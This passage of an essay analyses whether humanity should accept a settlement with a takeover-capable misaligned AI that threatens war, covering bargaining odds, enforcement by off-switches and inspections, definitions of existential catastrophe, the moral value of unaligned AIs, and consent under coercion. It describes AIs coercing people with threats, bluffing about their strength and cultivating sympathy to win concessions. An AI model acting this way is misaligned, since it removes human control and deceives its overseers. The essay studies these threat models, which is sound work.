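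Pettit's definition explains why a comfortable settlement could still be a serious loss, but it doesn't show that the loss is worse than death. Suppose that humans would all die if they lost the war, that the war has a 10% chance of ruining both sides, and that humans otherwise have a 5% chance of winning. Fighting then offers a 4.5% chance of a free life, so it is the better choice only for someone who values life at the AI's mercy at less than 4.5% of a free one. If the chance of winning were 20% instead of 5%, the threshold would rise to 18%. Many people living under dictatorships seem to value their lives at far more than either threshold.

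A person may still choose death over subjection for themselves. Russell approved of the American revolutionary Patrick Henry's demand for liberty or death, because Henry's death might have helped win liberty for others. But Russell rejected the slogan as a justification for nuclear war, which might leave nobody alive to be free. The same criticism would apply to a war that humans were likely to lose against an AI.

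### Making a settlement enforceable

All of these reasons for refusing become weaker if humans keep some power under the settlement. Suppose they could respond to a breach by destroying a fraction k of all resources, leaving the AI the rest. The AI would have 1 − s if it honoured a human share s, and 1 − k if it broke the deal. A risk-neutral AI would therefore honour the deal as long as k was larger than s. To protect a 10% share, humans would need to be able to destroy more than 10% of the total, and the AI would have to believe that they would do it.

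They might do this by controlling an off-switch or something the AI needed, such as its launch sites. Goldstein expects such terms to be unusually hard to negotiate, because they make the AI less powerful. But an AI that sincerely wanted a settlement might accept some of them, since humans would otherwise have little reason to believe its promises. The arrangement would also have to be affordable, since Powell shows that states may prefer war if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

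This kind of enforcement would work only until the AI launched probes into space. Probes leaving at 99% of the speed of light would be practically impossible to catch, so damage on Earth would no longer threaten much of what the AI owned. Humans would need to secure their share before the launches, perhaps by sending their own probes or by inspecting the design of the AI's probes.

Slowing the shift in power would also help. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve other AI. In Powell's model, if war would still destroy 10%, a deal remains possible as long as the human chance of winning falls by less than about 11 percentage points.

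Inspections could support such limits. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his work with Alexandre Debs on states that gain power by investing in their armed forces. In their model, peace always prevails when rivals can see these investments perfectly, because a state does not begin a build-up that it knows would provoke a preventive war. Humans could try to get similar visibility by inspecting data centres and training runs. But inspections would restrain the AI only while humans could still carry out a damaging attack.

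People might rely less on punishment if they could verify the AI's intentions. DiGiovanni lists interpretability tools, which are used to study the internal workings of AI models, as one possible way to make an AI's commitments verifiable. Humans would have to be confident that a more capable AI could not make the tools give false results or change its goals after the inspection.

A settlement could address the fear of repeated demands by banning both sides from building new systems capable of takeover. Humans could also build a reputation beforehand by refusing empty threats from weaker systems and honouring fair bargains. A later AI would then have some evidence that negotiating in good faith works better than threatening.

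The objection to living at another's mercy would be the hardest to answer. If people could punish the AI for breaking the settlement, they would no longer depend entirely on its goodwill and, in Pettit's terms, would be less dominated. But the AI would still be far stronger and could overrule them on anything they couldn't defend. Someone who found that intolerable would have reason to fight even if the settlement was certain to hold.

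## The view that any such settlement is itself an existential catastrophe

People who take this position class such a settlement with human extinction because humanity would lose almost everything it could have become. They accept that the settlement might hold and that life under it might be pleasant. Whether they are right depends partly on how "existential catastrophe" is defined.

### Definitions that do not require extinction

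The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of existential risk, defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Only one of his four classes of existential risk, the "bangs", consists of sudden extinction. In another, the "shrieks", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One of his examples of a shriek is a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that takes over and pursues faulty goals.

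Bostrom (2013) reclassified existential catastrophes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. A settlement with an AI fits best in his class of "flawed realisation", where Earth-originating life develops nearly the most advanced technology possible but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that it achieves only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible, and "irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly fix it later. A future could contain vast numbers of very happy minds and still belong in this class if it lacked something else essential.

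In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines lost potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These might contain no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. A comfortable life in a few million galaxies hardly fits that last description. But in a passage that appears in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord also includes anything that locks in the present state of civilisation, if our potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term loss may be catastrophic.

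Definitions based on potential are awkward when a small chance of recovery remains. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, yet preventing the takeover was clearly worth almost any sacrifice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Under this definition, the takeover is one existential catastrophe, and losing the remaining chance of escape would be another.

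The philosopher Hilary Greaves makes this more exact. In the basic version of the definition that Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, develops, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)].

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future before the event, E(V | C) is its expected value given that C happens, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The fraction α sets how large the loss must be relative to extinction. Greaves suggests 90% but also considers 50% reasonable. She rejects definitions based only on extinction as too narrow, and argues that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

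### The argument

The argument that every settlement would be an existential catastrophe runs as follows:

1. A takeover-capable AI will accept a settlement only if it does at least as well as it would expect to do in a war.
2. In a war, it would expect to get most of the future's resources.
3. If humanity permanently loses most of those resources, it loses most of its potential.
4. Every settlement that the AI would accept is therefore an existential catastrophe.

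In the running example, where the AI has a 95% chance of winning, humans keep at most 14.5% of future resources. Keeping 14.5% is an 85.5% loss compared with keeping everything, which counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. With the 90% threshold, a settlement that left humans 5% would count as an existential catastrophe, but one that left them 12% would not.

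Ord leaves his threshold for existential catastrophe vague but writes that "very little remains" after one. That description is hard to apply to 14.5% of the reachable universe, which is about 599 million galaxies. Convergence Analysis would reserve the term for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential and put smaller permanent losses in a separate category, without treating them as unimportant.

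The AI might also expect less than half from a war. An AI with only a 55% chance of winning still counts as takeover-capable. If war destroyed 10% of the resources, that AI would expect 0.55 × 0.9 = 49.5%, and humans could keep just over half. But an AI with a 95% chance of winning would settle for half only if war would destroy more than 47% of the resources.

These figures assume that the AI is risk-neutral. Forethought considers a risk-neutral AI that wants to make paperclips and has a 50% chance of taking over. Humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe, so most of the universe would become paperclips. An AI might instead find four times the resources only twice as good. If war in the running example carries a one-in-ten chance of ruining both sides, this AI has an 85.5% chance of getting everything. It would accept a guaranteed share of about 73% instead, so humans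 could keep up to 27%. The argument is therefore strongest against an AI that is almost sure to win and always wants more.

### A comfortable life on a sliver

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov explains how people could live very well and still have suffered a vast loss. He expects them to live well partly because a superintelligent AI would have no use for them, and so no motive to exploit them. Farmed animals suffer because people profit from them, and conquerors mistreated many populations for similar reasons. His forecast also depends on the AI caring slightly about people, which he thinks it might learn to do from training on human writing. He compares this to the way people would probably not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if they could save it safely and with few resources.

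One commenter thought this outcome required an AI to value people within a narrow range. If it valued them a little less, it might let them die out, and if it valued them a little more, it might share real power. A settlement could make survival less dependent on how much the AI valued people, as long as they had some way to enforce it.

On Nesov's account, people living within the human share would lose the chance to develop into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because they would have too little matter for computation.

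Bostrom calculates that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ lives of normal length if a billion people could live on it for another billion years. He estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵² if most minds ran on computers. An AI that left people only the Earth would leave room for more than a million future lives for each person now alive, but this would be only one part in 10³⁶ of the lives the universe could support.

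### Whether lost resources mean lost potential

Bostrom's comparison assumes that each life adds the same value no matter how many others there are. Someone who thinks value levels off with scale could deny that losing most resources means losing most of humanity's potential. If 14.5% of the resources could provide 60% of the possible value, a settlement that left humans with that share would destroy only 40% of humanity's potential, which is below both of Greaves's thresholds.

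People may also care about humanity's future for reasons that have little to do with its size. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards that future as a shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society and the lives of our grandchildren. Bostrom thinks this view supports preventing existential catastrophes in general. But it seems to count much more clearly against extinction than against a secure settlement, because most of what Adams lists could continue with a small share of resources.

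Bostrom, however, points out that people may not yet know what is most worth having, so they should keep their options open. A permanent settlement would give up most of the universe before anyone knew what it could be used for. This is a reason for caution even for someone who doubts that more galaxies would make the future much better.

The argument also assumes that the AI would do little of value with its part, which none of the definitions guarantees. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which on its face includes an AI that people built. Ord, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, says that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. Greaves thinks that a takeover by an intelligent, sentient AI need not be a catastrophe. She adds that a takeover by an AI that felt nothing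 might not be one either, if the AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

The assumption seems safe for an AI that filled its galaxies with paperclips. Bostrom's example of a flawed realisation is a world in which machines without consciousness replace people, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. Nesov addresses the question by defining the future of humanity to include minds very unlike ours that develop out of present civilisation, but to exclude alien AIs unless people properly understood them and, on reflection, endorsed them as a good part of that future.

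### Two baselines

A settlement that destroyed most of humanity's potential might still be worth accepting. The loss looks large compared with a world where nobody had built the AI, but that world is no longer available once the AI exists and has made its demand. People then have to compare the settlement with the options that remain.

The table below applies both comparisons to a settlement that leaves humans 10% of future resources. It assumes value is linear in resources and gives no weight to what the AI does with its share.

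| Situation before the settlement | Expected human share | Effect of a 10% settlement |
|---|---|---|
| No such AI exists, and humanity has an 80% chance of keeping everything | 80% | Loses 87.5% of the expected share |
| No such AI exists, and humanity has a 15% chance of keeping everything | 15% | Loses a third of the expected share |
| The AI has made its demand, and the alternative is war | 4.5% | More than doubles the expected share |

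In the top row, the settlement is an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold but narrowly misses the 90% threshold. In the middle row, humanity's prospects were already so poor that losing them to a settlement would meet neither threshold. This follows from measuring loss against expected value, and people who measure it against the best possible future would disagree.

In the bottom row, the settlement adds 5.5 percentage points to an expected share of 4.5%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe". Greaves's version requires a gain at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future. Agreeing to the 10% would therefore be a eucatastrophe if war had seemed certain, but it is a catastrophe compared with the top row.

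Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. They place the existential catastrophe at the start of the regime, because humanity had already lost its future before the eruption. By the same reasoning, humanity would lose most of its future when the AI became able to take it, and signing a settlement would mainly acknowledge that loss.

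Greaves describes a case that supports this reading, in which people living under a dictatorship hope to overthrow it, then discover that its AI technology has made it permanent. She thinks the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe rather than a catastrophe itself, although she accepts that someone could reasonably disagree.

Signing a settlement could itself be an existential catastrophe if the AI were bluffing. Suppose humans had a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the resources. They could then expect 81% of the resources from war, so accepting 10% would mean giving up nearly 88% of that, and they might never find out. On the approach Greaves prefers, whether signing was a catastrophe depends on the evidence of the person judging it. An observer who knew the AI's real strength would conclude that the signers had caused a disaster, even though signers with good reason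 to believe the bluff would think they had avoided one.

### Why the label is not a reason to refuse

Refusing a settlement would most likely lead to a lost war, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom notes that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. One could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. A settlement that left people a tenth of the universe would fit this description if the alternative were extinction.

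Bostrom also proposes a rule, maxipok, that could turn the label into a reason to fight. It tells people to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If every settlement is a catastrophe, accepting one gives no chance of an OK outcome, while fighting gives a 5% chance in the running example. Someone who followed the rule literally would fight even if the AI offered 14.5%, more than three times what war was worth, and would still fight if the chance of victory fell to one in a million.

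But Bostrom describes maxipok as a rule of thumb with no absolute validity. It is useful for setting priorities while people can still make an OK outcome more likely without unreasonable sacrifice. When nearly every available outcome is a catastrophe, the rule ignores differences between them that matter a great deal. Following it here would make sense only for someone who thought that humans having hundreds of millions of galaxies was barely better than extinction.

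### The case for delay

Whether such a settlement counts as an existential catastrophe does matter before anyone builds an AI capable of takeover. Estimates of extinction risk, such as Barnett's figure of around 5%, leave out futures in which people survive with a small share of resources. Someone who accepted the argument above would add the chance that humanity peacefully loses most of its future, which could be much larger than the chance of extinction. A developer could not claim to have dealt with existential risk merely because its AI would probably be willing to negotiate.

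If value is linear in resources, even a small reduction in the chance of such a settlement is worth a lot. Suppose a safety measure shifted one percentage point of probability from a settlement that leaves humanity 10% of resources to an outcome where humanity keeps everything. On average, this would save 0.9% of the reachable universe, or about 37 million galaxies. That is 18 times humanity's 0.05% share in the case where the AI is 99.9% sure of winning.

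Nesov uses similar reasoning to argue for a long pause in the development of the most capable systems. If AI gave humanity its small share within ten years, people would have given up the much larger share they might have obtained by waiting, which he suggests might take as little as 1,000 years. Humanity would lose little on a cosmic scale by waiting, and Bostrom considers even a delay of several million years brief in this context.

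Something else might destroy humanity during a pause on AI. Nesov replies that almost all the existential risks over such a period come from human activity, so a world that could enforce the pause could probably control those risks too. This is reasonable for a pause of a few decades. But over 1,000 years, even a 0.1% annual risk would leave humanity only about a 37% chance of surviving, compared with about 95% over 50 years. Someone who valued resources linearly would still prefer a 37% chance of most of the universe to a certain 0.05%, provided that people had learned by then to build an AI that shared their goals.

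A long pause is much worse for people alive now, because nearly all of them would die before it ended, and advanced AI might have extended their lives. Nesov points to cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He takes its unpopularity as a sign that few people seriously hold this objection. One commenter declined cryonics for other reasons, doubting that a restored brain would continue the same person's experience and that anyone would maintain the storage through a period of upheaval.

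Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would not live to see it. He left open whether to define a desirable future that way. On that definition, a 1,000-year pause would be an existential catastrophe, but a settlement that gave living people very long lives on a small share of the universe might not be.

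## The view that ceding resources to an AI need not be a loss

Ceding most future resources to an AI destroys most of humanity's potential only if the AI does little of value with them. Some people think it might do a great deal of value, because they regard AIs as humanity's descendants, think that AIs' own welfare counts, or doubt that human values deserve priority over other values. Each of these reasons depends on the AI having a different trait, which a misaligned AI might lack.

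### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away, as ageing parents do, while the machines went out into the universe. He thought little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), holds a similar view. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he gives four reasons for thinking that humans will inevitably lose their place as the most powerful beings: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and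 power over time.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or to people who have augmented themselves with AI. He accepts that some of these futures would be bad, so his argument predicts who will hold power but not whether they will use it well. His optimism comes from a view of cosmic history in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things now design new minds. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

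Sutton also thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that people would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. He thought people should act like parents who don't plan their children's careers but do teach them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

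A misaligned AI is a child whose education failed in this sense. It may have learned a lot from human writing, but its goals conflict with ours. Moravec's hope that the machines would remember us also depends on them wanting to, or at least finding it useful.

Sutton's own conditions for a good transition are hard to reconcile with a settlement made under threat. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that he said in a September 2025 speech that both AI and human flourishing come from "decentralized cooperation". Humans who hand over most of the universe to avoid a war are not cooperating voluntarily. Faggella interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of a series on what would make an AI a "worthy successor", which implies that some successors could be unworthy.

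### The welfare of the AIs themselves

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett argues from total utilitarianism rather than from kinship. On this view, the best future contains the greatest total welfare, whoever enjoys it. A being counts if it is conscious, on one version, or if it has preferences, on another. Neither version gives extra weight to human preferences, so a universe full of satisfied AIs could be as good as one full of satisfied humans.

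Critics usually reply that misaligned AIs might not be conscious, or might want something as pointless as paperclips. Barnett answers that a civilisation could consist of conscious paperclip-makers who enjoyed their work. A person's desire for a luxury watch seems to him no more worthy than an AI's desire for a paperclip, yet satisfying it can still improve that person's life. He also suspects that consciousness arises readily in sophisticated minds. Octopuses and humans both seem conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago.

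Barnett then questions whether humans would do much better. Few people are total utilitarians, and he expects most to spend their wealth on themselves and their families. Many would also preserve natural areas, although data centres on the same land might run enormous numbers of conscious minds. He finds it plausible that aligning AI with human preferences is roughly neutral by utilitarian standards, though clearly good for people alive today. Elsewhere, he calls ranking human values above AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal.

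The main objection is that the resources could go to a wealthy world of unconscious machines, which Bostrom compared in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to a Disneyland without children. He thought competition might produce such a world, because the most efficient minds might be collections of specialised parts with no inner experience.

Barnett replies that efficiency would shape the AI workforce in much the same way whether or not humans were in charge. But if Bostrom is right that unconscious workers are cheaper, then in a future that humans control, those workers would at least serve people who can enjoy the results, while the AI's galaxies might contain no one who can enjoy them. A fairly small number of humans who deliberately created happy lives could also add more welfare than everyone else's spending.

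A misaligned AI would meet the condition in the preference version of Barnett's argument more easily than the one in the consciousness version, because a system that bargains over galaxies plainly has preferences of some sort. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is open to respecting sophisticated agents even if they feel nothing. He imagines aliens who study human minds and decide that we don't matter because we lack some feature of theirs. But he does not think preferences alone determine what is good, since sadists have preferences too.

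The value of the AI's share also depends on how many beings live in it. An AI could own 4 billion galaxies and enjoy owning them, yet fill them with machinery that feels nothing. The only welfare there would then be that of a single mind, perhaps a very large one. For the AI's share to be worth close to what humans could make of it, it would have to contain a great many beings whose lives went well, and evidence that the negotiating AI is conscious would not show that it will contain them.

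Some people would still mind losing the galaxies even if the AIs in them flourished. Barnett calls one such attitude "human species preservationism" and considers it unfair discrimination. He points out that someone who held it would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result. But people can want their own culture and projects to continue without thinking that other beings' interests count for less, just as they can favour their own children without despising anyone else's.

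### Trusting minds with other values

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He separates whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether its choices would make the universe good, two questions that sympathetic people tend to confuse. An AI could deserve protection from cruelty and still be a terrible choice to run everything. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano says that comparing AIs to corporations is as accurate as comparing them to children. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through the universe pursuing a strange equivalent of profit.

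Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He counts an AI as a good successor only if people should prefer giving it control to a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. His argument begins with the golden rule. If another civilisation were deciding whether to let us exist, we would want it to be generous, so we should consider being generous to minds that are as foreign to us as aliens.

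He illustrates this with a procedure that he admits is implausible. People would simulate the evolution of an alien civilisation and test whether its members would hand over control to others rather than risk extinction. They would give the real world only to a civilisation that passed. If every decent civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would need to risk extinction. The test excludes civilisations that take control and never give it up. An AI that threatens war unless it gets most of the universe would appear to fail.

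Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is more willing to give up control, and argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect on moral questions. But the proposal covers only AIs that are aligned, coherent and well tested, so it offers little support for ceding the future to a misaligned one.

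Reflection alone might not improve a misaligned AI's values. In another essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith discusses an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. False beliefs about the world lead an AI to make wrong predictions, which give it a reason to correct those beliefs. Bad goals produce no such errors, so an AI might reflect for a million years and still want paperclips. On this view, people who understood the AI's values would have to endorse them, and it wouldn't be enough for the values to survive the AI's own reflection.

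Yudkowsky also thinks that small differences in values can be ruinous. Two sets of values may lead to similar choices in everyday life but very different ones for someone with the power to rearrange galaxies. A powerful AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom, for instance, might repeat one perfect experience forever.

Carlsmith points out that this argument also applies to people. Some of his friends would accept a universe of repeated bliss, which would make them little better than paperclip-makers by Yudkowsky's standard. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and perhaps not even their own later selves. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and thinks very many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But anyone who trusts other humans despite their different values needs to explain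 why a misaligned AI is too different to trust. Humans' shared biology and upbringing may be the reason, though an AI trained on human writing will share some of that upbringing.

*Being nicer than Clippy* describes a hypothetical society in which some humans love paperclips. They obey the law, treat everyone kindly and work so productively that they come to own most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a share that is ample by today's standards. Carlsmith thinks turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would still be "a catastrophic waste of potential". But he considers it very different from killing people and taking their property, since distant galaxies do not really belong to us. He compares it to one country beating another to uninhabited land.

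Under Carlsmith's distinction, an AI that threatened war to obtain its galaxies would be an aggressor, however many it left for humans, while one that acquired them peacefully would be a competitor that humans would have little excuse for attacking. Carlsmith still thinks that AIs with different values should plausibly have some say over the future if they share the world with us and their welfare matters. That is a reason to offer them a share freely, but it does not justify a demand for nearly everything.

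### What the AI's part is worth

The disagreement can be put as a single number. Let v be the value of the AI's use of its resources, as a fraction of what humans would have made of the same resources. If v is 0, the AI's galaxies are worthless, and if v is 1, they are as good in its hands as in ours. A settlement that leaves humans a share h is then worth

h + v(1 − h),

and the loss compared with keeping everything is (1 − h)(1 − v). For a human share of 10%, the loss is 90% when v is 0, 45% when v is 0.5, and 9% when v is 0.9.

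A war that the AI wins also leaves it in charge of resources, and these are worth v too. In the running example, where humans have a 5% chance of winning and war carries a one-in-ten chance of ruining both sides, fighting is worth

0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95v) = 0.045 + 0.855v.

The table compares this with a settlement that leaves humans 10%. It splits the gain from settling into two parts, both in percentage points of the total value at stake. The first part comes from humans getting 10% instead of the 5% they would expect from a war that destroyed nothing. The second comes from avoiding the destruction a war would cause.

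| v | Total gain from settling | Gain from a larger human share | Gain from avoiding destruction | Least that humans should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 6.6 | 3.75 | 2.9 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.75 | 2.5 | 5.25 | Nothing |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Nothing |

At v = 0, nearly all the gain comes from the extra galaxies that humans receive, while at v = 1 it comes entirely from avoiding the destruction. Once v exceeds about 0.31, handing over everything peacefully is better than fighting, even if deaths are left out of the comparison. Christiano's standard for a good successor is much higher. If extinction is worth nothing, his gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor needs a v above 0.9.

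Asked for a number, Christiano guessed that good successors could recover about 25% of the value that people would lose by building an unaligned AI, but said more thought might move the figure to 0% or above 90%. Someone who thought the AI's future had a 25% chance of being as good as ours, and would otherwise be worthless, would also use a v of 0.25.

These results depend on war being destructive. Consider the AI that is 99.9% sure of winning and offers 0.05%. If war destroyed nothing and humans won the other 0.1% of the time, refusing would be better at every v below 1, although the advantage would shrink from 0.05 percentage points at v = 0 to 0.005 at v = 0.9. A high v makes the division of the galaxies less important, but this is a reason to concede only if war risks ruin.

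The value of v could also be negative. An AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of workers that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to direct them. Carlsmith argues in *The stakes of AI moral status* that the possibility of AI suffering carries enormous moral stakes. At v = −1, where the AI's galaxies are as bad as ours would be good, humans should demand at least 9.5%. The minimum never exceeds 14.5%, however bad the AI's plans, because if humans get 14.5%, the AI controls no more than it would expect to control after a war.

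Deaths matter more as v approaches 1, because the number of galaxies humans own makes little difference to the total. Barnett thinks human extinction from AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. Someone who agreed with him would bargain mainly for the safety of living people and control of the Earth, and would give up distant galaxies for little in return.

Humans who think this way would bargain from a weaker position if the AI knew their view. An AI that could make the final offer would have to leave 4.5% to people who put v at 0, but only about 1.2% to people who put it at 0.25. The difference of about 138 million galaxies gives the AI a strong reason to persuade people that its future would be wonderful. Christiano worried that developers would soon be able to build systems optimised to attract sympathy, and that anyone who doubted them would look like a moral monster.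 People deciding what to concede would need evidence about the AI's values that did not come from the AI.

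## The view that no one may sign away humanity's future

Some people believe that nobody has the right to accept such a settlement, even if the AI would keep its word and most people would live well under it. A president or the head of an AI company could sign it, but it would govern billions of people now and perhaps far more later, most of whom would never have agreed to it.

Political philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about a close parallel, in which a defeated people submits to a conqueror to survive. They disagree about whether a promise made under threat binds the person who makes it, and whether that person can bind anyone else.

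### Promises made in fear

Hobbes argued in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that promises made out of fear are binding. Where no law says otherwise, someone who promises an enemy a ransom for his life must pay it, because he got his life in exchange. Likewise, a weaker prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless a new and just cause of fear arises. The original fear doesn't excuse him, because it didn't stop him from promising.

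In another chapter, *Of Dominion Paternall and Despoticall*, Hobbes adds that fear lies behind every government. People choose a ruler because they fear one another, and submit to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear cancelled promises, nobody would owe obedience to any state. A conqueror can therefore gain the right to rule, but only when the defeated promise to obey in return for their lives and bodily liberty. Captives in chains have made no such promise and may justly kill their captor.

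Locke (1690), in *Second Treatise of Government*, compares an unjust conqueror to a robber who breaks into a house and forces the owner at dagger-point to sign it over. The deed gives the robber no title, and a ruler who did the same would have no better claim. Promises extorted by unjust force "bind not at all", and whoever extorts one should release the victim from it, just as a horse thief should return the horse. Locke objects to the wrong done by the person who makes the threat, so he can accept that governments begin in fear and still reject the conqueror's treaty.

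An AI that threatened war unless it received most of the universe would closely resemble Locke's robber. The comparison is less clear if humans started the war, for instance by attacking an AI that would have left them alone. But Locke limits what even a just victor may take. The victor gains power over the lives of those who fought him and may claim compensation for his losses, but he may not take their country. Locke reasons that a war seldom destroys more than a few years' harvest, which is worth far less than the permanent inheritance of the land. By that standard, no damage humans did to an AI on Earth could entitle it to billions of galaxies.

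Locke's rule protects the weak after they sign, but it could hurt them while they are still negotiating. A kidnapper has less reason to release his captive if he knows that a promise of ransom is worthless. An AI that expected humans to repudiate the settlement as soon as they could might offer them less, or insist on disarming them first.

Hobbes's rule makes a bargain easier to strike, but he also sets limits. When both sides are to perform later and no higher power can enforce the agreement, any reasonable suspicion makes it void, and whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". No higher power could enforce an agreement between humanity and an AI capable of takeover, so people who disarmed in return for galaxies later would be taking that risk. Hobbes also holds that a promise not to defend one's own life is always void. On his account, humans could bind themselves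 to give up resources, but not to refrain from resisting if the AI tried to kill them.

### What people can give away

A willing promise can also fail if it gives away something the promiser doesn't have. Locke argues that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and that nobody has absolute power over his own life. The law of nature gives each person only the power he needs to preserve himself and the rest of mankind. A legislature holds the combined power of its citizens, so it has no absolute power either. It also can't hand lawmaking to someone else, because the people authorised it to make laws, "and not to make legislators". In Locke's view, a government that subjects its people to a foreign power dissolves itself.

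Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* (1762) that force cannot create a duty. People yield to it out of necessity, or at most out of prudence. He adds that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. A father may agree to conditions for their safety and well-being while they are young, but he may not hand them over irrevocably. A people may make agreements with outsiders, but it may not give up part of itself or submit to another sovereign, because that would violate the agreement that made it a people.

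In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill explains why the law refuses to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill thinks society should usually respect a person's voluntary choices because they are evidence that he finds what he chose at least bearable. A slave can make no further choices, so the fact that he remains a slave is no evidence that he still finds it bearable. Mill concludes that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom."

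All three arguments are mainly about handing over people. A settlement that instead ceded matter and left humans to govern themselves would be much easier to defend. Mill thinks people should be free to withdraw from almost any engagement, except those that concern money or things worth money. Locke writes that where there is more land than the inhabitants possess and use, anyone may use what lies waste. Nobody possesses or uses the distant galaxies, so ceding them would mean giving up an opportunity rather than anyone's property.

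European colonists used that argument to justify taking land that other people were already using in ways the colonists did not recognise. The argument also gets weaker as the human share shrinks. An AI that owned 99.95% of everything could rule the remaining 0.05% whatever the settlement said, so people would have given away their self-government as well as the galaxies.

### Dissenters, descendants and outsiders

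Even if most people wanted to accept, they might not have the right to decide for everyone else. Rousseau argues that a hundred men who want a master have no right to vote on behalf of ten who do not, unless everyone has first agreed to majority rule. Locke is less strict, and treats the majority's consent to a tax as the consent of each taxpayer. But both are writing about a political community that already exists. Citizens of a democracy have arguably accepted that they will sometimes lose votes, whereas humanity as a whole has never agreed to obey a majority of its members, so a world referendum would lack that earlier agreement.

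One way to avoid this problem would be to let each person decide alone whether to submit. Hobbes says that when a group is plainly too weak to defend itself even if it unites, each member may flee or submit as he thinks best, like a few soldiers surprised by an army. This would respect the consent of those who submit, but it would not protect them if others kept fighting and the AI could not, or would not, distinguish them from the fighters.

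Descendants would greatly outnumber the people who could vote on a permanent settlement. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth alone, people now alive are fewer than one in a million of those it would bind. Rousseau thought an arbitrary government could be legitimate only if every generation were free to accept or reject it, and it would then no longer be arbitrary. Locke thought the descendants of a conquered people keep the right to throw off a government imposed by force and to recover what their ancestors owned. His example is the Greek Christians under Turkish rule.

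Hobbes disagrees with this view too. He holds that the master of a servant is also master of the servant's children, and that a child owes obedience to whoever keeps it alive. By this rule, an AI that spared humanity could claim the obedience of every later generation. But the rule rewards the power to kill, since the AI would earn its claim merely by not using that power.

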